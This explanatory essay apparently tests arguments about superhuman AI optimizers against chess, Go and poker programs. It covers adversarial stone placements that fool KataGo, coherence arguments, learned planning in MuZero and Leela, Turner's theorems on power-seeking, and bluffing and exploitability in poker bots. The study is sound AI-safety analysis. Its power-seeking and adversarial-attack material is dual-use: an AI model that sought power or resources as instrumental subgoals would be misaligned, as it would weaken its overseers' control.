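An inconsistency matters more if it changes the program's move. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games of Go and added one or two stones that made no practical difference, usually in territory that one player already controlled. They looked for positions where KataGo had originally chosen a good move but now chose a losing one. They judged the moves with a KataGo network running 800 simulations, giving it the original good move as a hint.

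In one example, Black could capture a large white group. After the researchers added two irrelevant stones elsewhere, KataGo saved four black stones instead and let the white group live.

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo's search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, had played against itself. With 25 simulations per move, they could induce a losing move in every game. With 50 simulations, they succeeded in 68% of the games, or 21% if they could add only one stone. They consider KataGo superhuman at 50 simulations because another program, MuZero, had reached that level with 50, but this is only indirect evidence about KataGo.

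Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed on the rest after more thought. They could always see that KataGo's move was wrong when it had chosen the move without search, but only 70% of the time when it had searched.

Many of the errors occurred because KataGo's network relied too heavily on the most recent move. If the same stones were played in a different order, the network could find the right answer. Apart from the rule against repeating positions, the order in which stones were played has no effect on the rest of a game of Go, so this is also a coherence failure. Averaging the network's move probabilities over two orders reduced the success rate of attempts to fool it with one added stone from 84% to 58%.

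Wang and colleagues, who discovered the ring attack, objected that these positions are unrealistic, and Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no systematic way to steer a program into one. An opponent can't normally add two stones to the board between moves, so these experiments reveal gaps in KataGo's judgment without showing that it would lose games because of them. The ring attack, by contrast, wins games against KataGo from the normal starting position.

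### Do these failures contradict the claim?

Yudkowsky summarizes the coherence claim by saying that, given strong and general enough optimization, "we do not think we can predict, in advance, any coherence violation". If "any" includes tiny violations, Leela is a counterexample, because anyone who has seen the table can predict that about one pawnless position in five will produce a difference of more than 0.05.

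But his argument is about violations large enough to matter and simple enough for people to foresee, and on those the evidence mostly supports him. Fluri and colleagues found the large failures by checking hundreds of thousands of positions, without knowing in advance which ones would fail. The reliance on recent moves in Go comes closer to allowing a prediction, since it suggests what kind of stone might distract KataGo. Even so, finding the errors at 50 simulations took an average of about 90,000 evaluations per game by the KataGo under attack and 42,000 by the judge.

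The exception for harmless incoherence probably covers many of the small failures. A programmer could make Leela consistent on mirrored boards by evaluating both the original position and its mirror image and averaging the results. But this would take about twice as long, and Leela could use that time to search more deeply. Doubling the search from 400 to 800 simulations reduced the share of recommended-move differences above 0.05 from 19.5% to 12.8%, and it presumably improves play too. There is little reason to add averaging to a program built to win unless it wins more games than deeper search does. A match between Leela with averaging and Leela without it, with equal thinking time, would show whether the inconsistency is harmless.

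### The objection that coherence is empty

Some critics think no behaviour could disprove the coherence claim, because any behaviour counts as coherent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that every sequence of actions maximizes some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to all others. For example, the traveller who pays $150 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back may enjoy the round trip itself.

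Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's argument that maximizing some utility function doesn't imply having a goal, because all behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. Fernandez accepts the logic but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Richard Ngo developed the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He asked what the utility function ranks. If it ranks entire histories of the universe, Shah is right that no behaviour is incoherent. If it ranks states of the world at a single moment, travelling in a circle looks incoherent, but so do some reasonable goals. For example, someone might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information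 to show whether they succeeded.

The traveller also never returns to the same state, because they are older and remember the trip. To call the trip incoherent, we have to decide that these differences don't matter, and no theorem determines which differences an agent should care about. Ngo would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which he admits is subjective. He later said he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

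Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, makes a different criticism in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that no theorem shows that maximizing expected utility is the only way to avoid plainly worse results.

An agent may be unable to compare some options. Suppose it can't rank a trip to Oslo against a trip to Rome, and adding $10 to the Rome trip doesn't help it decide. No utility function fits these preferences, because Oslo would need the same utility as both Rome alone and Rome plus $10, and the agent prefers Rome plus $10 to Rome alone. The agent could trade Rome plus $10 for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome alone, and end up $10 poorer. But it can avoid this loss without ranking Oslo against Rome if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already given up.

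Defenders reply that this standard is too strict. They think a coherence theorem only has to show that avoiding a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour requires a particular kind of consistency.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about what follows from his observation. Her organisation, AI Impacts, accepts in its overview, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, that any history is compatible with coherence. But an agent that wastes something it cares about through inconsistent choices still has a reason to become more consistent. If our traveller wants money, going in circles still loses them $150, even if some other agent might enjoy it.

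Grace's reply works if the agent already has preferences that its behaviour can frustrate. But it doesn't show how to identify those preferences from behaviour alone, which was much of Ngo's concern.

### What changes when the goal is winning

The rules of chess and Go define the utility function, so we don't have to infer it from the program's behaviour. They also determine which differences between positions matter. Rotating a chess board without pawns or castling can't affect the result, so this case differs from that of the sunburned traveller. The Oslo example doesn't apply either, because a chess program gives every position a number and can therefore compare any two.

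Researchers can also put a program in any position and record what it would do. Any single history of behavior fits some utility function, but it is much harder to find one that fits a program's evaluations of hundreds of thousands of positions when the rules of the game set the value of winning and require some of those evaluations to match.

The coherence claim implies that a chess program maximizes its expected result. If Leela instead maximized a utility function that assigns higher value to boards facing a certain way, it would not fit that claim. The checks on Leela could have found no inconsistencies or a great many, so the objection that the coherence claim is empty fails for them.

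This does not refute Shah or Ngo. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* uses "strong coherence" for a system whose choices maximize the expected value of one fixed utility function over states, and doubts that people or animals fit that description. A chess program comes close because its designers chose the goal. Its consistency is therefore little evidence about whether an AI without such an obvious goal would develop one.

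Games can also test Grace's claim about pressure, but the existing results are mixed. If a program becomes more consistent with more search, that isn't much evidence for the claim, since a complete search would be consistent anyway. Comparing different programs is more informative. Lan and colleagues attacked the value networks of four Go programs and found Leela Zero's harder to fool than KataGo's, though KataGo won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero. When they attacked the programs' choice of moves instead, KataGo was the hardest to fool.

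A better test would run the same checks on successive networks from a single training run, using the same amount of search for each. If Grace is right, the inconsistencies that lose games should shrink fastest.

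## Planning, learned models and subgoals inside the game

According to the theory of superhuman optimizers, they choose actions by foreseeing the consequences. Their skill could instead consist mostly of trained habits, such as putting a knight on a certain kind of square because similar moves worked in training. Both kinds of player could win in familiar positions, but a planner can find a new route to its goal when the usual one is blocked. The difference also matters for the claim that optimizers pursue resources and safety as instrumental subgoals, meaning for the sake of later results.

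AlphaZero plans in at least one sense, since it runs an explicit tree search. It isn't obvious how much of its strength comes from that search, or whether its network also plans.

### How far habit alone goes

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. The ratings below come from games between programs, so they aren't comparable to human ratings.

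| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's policy network would score about one point in 55 games against the version with search, and Leela's about one in 27. The value networks do better on their own. To choose a move with one, the program evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, and this small amount of lookahead may explain the difference.

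Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to imitate Stockfish. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each of about 15 billion moves in positions from human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The network learned to predict these estimates and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95% of 10,000 puzzles. Only about 1% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so memorised answers can't explain the result. In the tournament, it finished about 400 rating points below the version of Stockfish it had imitated.

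The network could draw or even lose from a winning position. It scored a checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in five the same, as a 100% chance of winning, and it had no record of its earlier moves, so it could start one winning plan and switch to another on the next turn. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five looked almost certain to win. The network's rating against humans therefore includes a little help from search.

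So imitation was enough for grandmaster-level play in fast games, but the strongest programs in the tournament all used search.

### MuZero's learned model

To search, a program must work out what follows each move it considers. AlphaZero does this with the rules of the game, while MuZero replaces them with a learned model consisting of three functions.

1. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as board positions or screens from a video game, into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers: $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$.
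2. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
3. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position: $(\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$.

To consider a pawn push followed by a particular reply, MuZero applies $h$ to the current position, $g$ to the pawn push, $g$ again to the reply, and $f$ to the result. Its tree search is much like AlphaZero's, except that it uses hidden states instead of board positions.

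During training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played, encodes the first position, and runs the dynamics function through the next five actions. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the loss

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The three terms in brackets compare the predicted reward with the actual reward $u$, the predicted value with a target $z$, and the predicted move probabilities with the search's visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. In board games, $z$ is the final result. No term compares the hidden state with the real position, so the hidden state can omit anything that doesn't help with these three predictions.

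Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, while using less computation per position. They also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score was 2,041%. It beat the previous best program in 42 of the 57 games.

Search helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, yet it matched a search that used the real rules when both had up to ten seconds. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still played well there when it used only its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that training had already given the network most of the benefit of searching.

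### Where the model goes wrong

Researchers call a model value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the right value to each of them, even if it gets everything else wrong:

$$v^{\pi}_{\text{model}}(s) = v^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ in the set}$$

For example, if a chess program never plays a certain sacrifice, a model that wrongly treats the sacrifice as losing can still be value-equivalent for the program's current policy. As the set of policies grows, fewer models are value-equivalent for all of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a small model can be sufficient for a restricted set of policies even if it simulates the environment poorly. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a mild assumption, a variant of MuZero's training loss pushes the model toward correct values for the policy that generated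 its data. The loss doesn't do this for other policies.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how much this matters. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the environment gave.

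For MuZero's own behaviour, the learned model's predictions were accurate one or two steps ahead and got worse over longer action sequences. Among sequences of equal length, the errors were largest for those MuZero was least likely to choose. Models from early in training also badly misjudged the agent's later, better policies in the pole and spacecraft tasks. A search with such a model may miss a better policy because the model estimates its value as too low.

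He and colleagues also tested planning directly. They removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, and estimated values by playing out random actions inside the model. This search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much worse than the same search with a perfect model. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the policy network's own choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. The guidance saves time, as it does in AlphaZero, and keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

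These tasks are much simpler than Go, and He and colleagues didn't test board games. Their results are compatible with MuZero's success at Go, because its policy network guided every search in that game. Repeating the unguided search in Go would show whether MuZero's model of the game is also poor in positions its usual play doesn't reach.

An optimizer can therefore become superhuman without an accurate model of its whole world, if its model accurately evaluates the plans it is likely to consider. This makes its skill weaker evidence that it could work out a strategy unlike anything it has tried. MuZero can still reach a very different strategy gradually, by changing its play a little, collecting new data and correcting the model, so the limitation matters most for plans that have to work the first time.

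### Look-ahead inside the network

A policy network might also plan internally, without external search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network, which has a Lichess rating above 2,600 without search.

In one chess puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Information about h4 is especially useful to a network that looks ahead, but not to one that merely recognises a typical knight sacrifice.

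Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers, and each layer has a separate list of numbers for every square. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and then on a slightly altered board. They chose the alteration because it had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on a weaker network's. They then copied the numbers for one square in one layer from the altered board into the original run. If this made the probability of the winning move much lower, the numbers for that square must have held information needed to choose it.

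The destination of the player's next move, h4 in this example, had an unusually large effect. Replacing its numbers in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the destination of the first move and the square that differed between the boards, had an average effect of only 0.55.

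Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. Zeroing one number in this component, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal numbers predicted the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the same method was applied to an untrained copy of the network.

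Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Their experiments therefore show that Leela's network can look ahead in difficult tactical positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary ones. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined positions with two roughly equal lines of play. When he disrupted the network's information about a later move in one line, it often became more likely to choose the first move of the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives. He also found traces of moves up to seven half-moves (single turns by either player) ahead, though those of the seventh were faint. The mechanisms varied with the type of position, and Cruz couldn't say whether they amount to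 true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Clearer evidence of planning comes from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no explicit model of the game and no search procedure. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

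Bush and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the agent's internal numbers, which way the agent would next push a box off each square, if at all. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the agent processed the level. In one example, the agent started with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time before a move.

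*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism by which another Sokoban network plans. Together, the two agents show that training on reward alone can produce planning in a network with no built-in planner, though neither is evidence about superhuman play specifically.

AlphaZero's network can learn to predict its search's choices through shortcuts, look-ahead of its own, or both. It is therefore too simple to divide AlphaZero into a search that plans and a network that relies only on shortcuts.

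Some of the resulting knowledge can also be taught to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that appear to go beyond existing human knowledge, and chose positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions after studying the examples. The study is small, but it suggests that part of AlphaZero's advantage over people lies in patterns that a human expert can learn to see, and not only in calculating more variations. Studying a few examples wouldn't have made the grandmasters calculate any faster.

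### Power as the average over many goals

Planning gives a player a reason to value things that aren't its final goal. Turner and colleagues made this idea precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

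Here $R$ is a goal, written as a reward for each state and drawn at random from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the greatest total reward an agent with that goal can expect starting from state $s$, with later rewards discounted by the factor $\gamma$ at each step. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets the current state's reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front rescales the total to an average per step.

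Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors. The room on the left has one exit, which leads to place A. The room on the right has three, which lead to B, C and D. Each place has a random value between 0 and 1. The agent stays forever in whichever place it reaches, and only that place's value matters to it. The left room then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such value, and the right room has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

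Each of the four places is equally likely to be the best, so the right-hand door is the better choice for three quarters of all goals. This doesn't depend on drawing the values evenly. Any four different values can be assigned to the places in 24 orders, and the highest value falls on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18.

The theorems generalise this counting argument to environments with suitable symmetries, where at least half the rearrangements of any reward function favour the choice that keeps more options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* (2022) raises the bound to three quarters for one small example, and suggests that perhaps only one goal in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) emphasises that the result follows from the structure of the environment and doesn't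 assume humanlike motives.

The theorems in the 2019 paper concern optimal policies, and even the best game programs don't play optimally. The theorems also describe what is optimal across many possible goals, whereas a chess program has only one. The paper also proves that a state with more POWER isn't always more likely to be part of the best plan.

### Material, mobility and a safe king

Despite that difference, chess has close counterparts to power. A player with more pieces (material) or more legal moves (mobility) can carry out more plans, and a safe king gives the player time to carry them out. If we gave chess players random goals, such as finishing with a knight on e5 or exchanging all the bishops, an extra rook would help with most of them. It helps with winning for a similar reason. Early in the game, a player can't tell which plan will work, and so benefits from a position that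 suits many.

In programs like AlphaZero, any preference for material or a safe king must come from training. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured such preferences in Leela's policy network, using formulas for king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish. For each position, they calculated how much each possible move would change each score, then averaged the changes, weighting each move by the probability the network gave it. If a move with a probability of 80% improves king safety by 10 points and one with a probability of 20% worsens it by 20, the network's preference for king safety is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or +4.

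They repeated this layer by layer, reading off the moves the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king, while later layers increasingly favoured protecting the network's own. This generally made the network stronger. The last layer added about 600 rating points in a tournament between the layers.

But it also produced some strange mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer of the network had found the winning move but the final output was a different move. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Its look-ahead still worked, and in 97% of these puzzles its value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to put less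 weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

The network had learned a preference for safety that usually helps it win, but in these positions it applied that preference even though its own look-ahead had found a better move. Search mostly corrects this. With enough simulations, Leela plays the sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training examples, it gave the winning move an average of 93% of its visits.

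A chess network can give up even king safety when doing so helps it win. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that found the grandmaster Nigel Short's famous king walk, in which White's king advances up a crowded board to help deliver checkmate.

The rules determine which subgoals are useful. In antichess, a chess variant with compulsory captures, players try to lose all their pieces, so extra material is usually a disadvantage. Mobility still helps, since a player with only one legal capture has to make it. In ordinary chess, limiting the opponent's moves is a good subgoal up to a point, but the game is a draw by stalemate if the opponent has no legal move and is not in check.

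Chess therefore gives the claim about instrumental subgoals only a little support. If programs trained only to win had not learned to gain material or protect the king, that would have been strong evidence against the claim. But people had known for centuries that both are useful, so most critics of the claim would have predicted that programs would learn them. Chess also does not test whether a program would protect itself outside the game, because nothing on the board corresponds to switching the program off.

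## Poker and Diplomacy programs against human opponents

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players hide their cards, and players of the board game Diplomacy make private deals that they may break. To win, a program has to bluff or negotiate. Poker is also useful for testing the claim about foreseeable errors, because researchers can sometimes calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from a program.

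The experiments below used Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips. One player starts each hand with a forced bet called the big blind, and researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). If the big blind is $100, 50 mbb is an average win of $5 a hand, roughly what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player.

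### Why a perfect player bluffs

Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 in the pot and one decision each. Alice's hand is equally likely to win or lose against Bob's, and only she knows which. She can bet $100 or go straight to comparing hands for the pot. If she bets, Bob can call or fold.

If Alice bets only her winning hands, Bob should always fold. She then wins the pot half the time, an average of $50. If she bets every hand, Bob should always call. She then wins $200 half the time and loses $100 the other half, which also averages $50.

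Alice does better by betting all her winning hands and half of her losing ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff. Bob risks $100 to win $200 when he calls, so calling and folding both earn him $0 on average. Alice averages $75 a hand whatever he does. If he always calls, she gets 0.5 × $200 − 0.25 × $100, and if he always folds, she gets 0.75 × $100.

Bob's best defence is to call half the time, so that bluffing gains Alice nothing on average. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, so its exploitability is zero.

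A poker program can learn to bluff without any concept of deceiving someone, because the calculation behind a bluff uses only the odds and the sizes of the bets.

### Learning from regret

Hold'em is far too large to solve this way by hand. Most strong poker programs use counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program plays against itself and keeps a running total for every action. The total, called the action's regret, measures how much better the program would have done by always choosing that action:

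$$R^T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[v^t(a) - \sum_b \sigma^t(b)\,v^t(b)\Big]$$

Here $v^t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $\sigma^t(b)$ is the probability the program gave to action $b$. In the next round, the program ignores actions with negative regret and chooses each of the others with probability proportional to its regret.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the program starts with a probability of one third for each choice. If the opponent plays paper, rock scores −1, paper 0 and scissors 1, while the program's mix averages 0. The regrets are then −1 for rock, 0 for paper and 1 for scissors, so the program always plays scissors in the second round.

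This time the opponent plays rock, and the program's scissors lose. Rock would have done 1 point better and paper 2 points better, which brings the totals to 0 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors. In the third round, the program plays paper with probability two thirds and scissors with probability one third.

The mix can keep swinging like this for a long time. But if both players learn by this rule, the average of each player's past mixes approaches one third for every choice.

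Once both players' average regret has fallen below a small number $\varepsilon$, the first player's average strategy earns at least the value of the game minus $2\varepsilon$ against any opponent. To see why, suppose the first player has earned an average of $u$ per game. No fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than $u+\varepsilon$ against the second player's average strategy, so the value of the game is at most $u+\varepsilon$. The same reasoning for the second player shows that the first player's average strategy earns at least $u-\varepsilon$ against anyone, which is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the value.

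Poker involves many decisions in a row, so the program keeps separate regrets for each group of situations a player can't tell apart, such as those that differ only in the opponent's cards. After a simulated hand, it calculates what the alternatives to each decision would have earned. It can do this because it controls both sides and can compute how each would have replied.

### Cepheus, which almost nobody could prove imperfect

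*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program for two-player limit hold'em, which has about 320 trillion decision points. Cepheus trained for 68.5 days on 200 computers, each with 24 processor cores, using a faster version of regret minimization.

Cepheus, a program that plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em, would lose an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (0.986 mbb) to a perfect counter-strategy. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays that counter-strategy for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. After those 61 million or so hands, this person would still have about a one-in-20 chance of being behind, because luck affects poker results so much.

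The team also measured how much older programs would lose to a perfect opponent and how much they lost in actual games against Cepheus.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0.986 | 0 |

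Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, yet a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb from it. Hyperborean became more exploitable between 2008 and 2009, but its results against Cepheus, an almost perfect opponent, improved. A program's match results can therefore improve while its worst-case performance gets worse.

Cepheus is the best example so far of a program without exploitable errors. No strategy can win more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand against it on average. But Cepheus achieved this by covering every decision in a game small enough to allow it, and the method doesn't carry over directly to larger games.

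### Tournament winners that lose more than a player who always folds

No-limit hold'em has over $10^{160}$ decision points. For years, the best programs solved a much smaller version of the game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then applied the solution to the full game.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested no-limit poker programs with a method called local best response, which has access to a program's whole strategy. After each of the program's actions, the method updates the probability of every hand the program could hold, then picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming nobody bets again.

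If a program in Alice's position bluffs with 80% of its losing hands instead of half, it bets a winning hand in 50% of deals and a losing hand in 40%, so 4 out of 9 bets are bluffs. Calling earns an average of $(4/9)\times\$200 - (5/9)\times\$100$, or about $33, so local best response will call every time. The method plays legal poker, so its winnings are a lower limit on what a perfect opponent could win.

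Lisý and Bowling tested four programs, including those that came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the top three finished within 24 mbb of each other. Using local best response, they found with 97.5% confidence that each of the four could be exploited for more than 3,180 mbb, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb.

Treating different hands as identical caused much of the losses. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had planned for only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 mbb to this program when restricted to those sizes, but won 2,403 mbb when it could use other sizes in the last two rounds. A true best response restricted to the same few sizes would have won 90 mbb, so a program that beats local best response may still be exploitable.

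These programs weren't superhuman, since no program had yet beaten top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. People also can't read a program's entire strategy during a game. The test resembles the computer attacks on KataGo more than Kellin Pelrine's wins by hand. It doesn't show that a person could have predicted the programs' errors.

### Libratus

Libratus was the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who shared $200,000 in prize money. It beat all four, winning an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, or $14.70 with a $100 big blind. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), Brown and Sandholm calculate that luck alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 matches, assuming the hands are independent.

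Libratus also begins with a solution to a smaller game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. But in the last two rounds of betting it calculates a more detailed strategy during play and treats every hand as distinct. If an opponent then makes a bet the blueprint doesn't cover, such as $150 when it covers only $100 and $200, Libratus solves the rest of the hand with that bet included. Earlier programs would have rounded the bet to $100 or $200.

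Solving one part of a hand separately can make a program easier to exploit. If the program picks the best reply to an opponent who keeps following the blueprint, the opponent can profit by switching to another strategy. Libratus therefore looks for a new strategy that leaves the opponent no better off than the blueprint did, with any hand they might sensibly hold. Brown and Sandholm compared the two approaches in a small version of poker where they could calculate exploitability. Picking the best reply to the blueprint raised it from 41 to 397 mbb, while Libratus's approach lowered it to about 10. In another small game, solving for unexpected bets instead of rounding them cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb.

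The poker programs' exploitability figures come only from small games, so the professionals' defeat is the main evidence about full-sized poker. Four experts playing for 20 days could search for weaknesses much more thoroughly than Niemeijer could in 20 games of Stratego against Ataraxos, but their play still wasn't a best response.

Libratus could also repair some gaps during the match. Each night, it identified the opening-round bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that the blueprint covered badly, then calculated responses to several of them. Although these repairs dealt only with bet sizes, they partly answer the objection that KataGo lost only because it couldn't learn between games.

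### Six players and no guarantee

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Its blueprint strategy took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144. During a hand, Pluribus assumes that each player might continue in any of four ways: following the blueprint, or folding, calling or raising more often than the blueprint does. A lopsided strategy would do badly against at least one of these, so the search favours balanced ones. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, because otherwise its bets might reveal its cards.

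Brown and Sandholm ran two experiments with professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In one, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. In the other, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus, which could not collude with each other.

| Experiment | Hands | Pluribus's average win (mbb) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| one Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
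| five copies, one professional (both players) | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |
| five copies against Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| five copies against Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |

These figures include a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. Even so, the first result is compatible with a true win rate from about −1 to 97 mbb, and the result against Ferguson alone could easily be luck. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that Pluribus is superhuman, though weaker than the evidence for Libratus from its 120,000 hands.

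With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the person who uses it. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing alone. But if two players secretly agree to choose the same side each time, the third, still playing the equilibrium strategy, will be the odd one out half the time and lose an average of $1 a round.

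There can also be many equilibria that don't fit together. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a circle and want to be far from the others. Three sellers could space themselves evenly at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, or at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. If each seller follows a different arrangement, they could end up at 12, 5 and 10, with two of them only two hours apart. This problem doesn't arise in a two-player game like heads-up poker, because any equilibrium strategy for one side works with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

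With six players, regret minimization still keeps average regret low but isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm aimed instead for the practical goal of consistently beating strong humans. Pluribus's winnings stayed fairly steady over the 12 days of the first experiment, which suggests the professionals didn't find a weakness to exploit.

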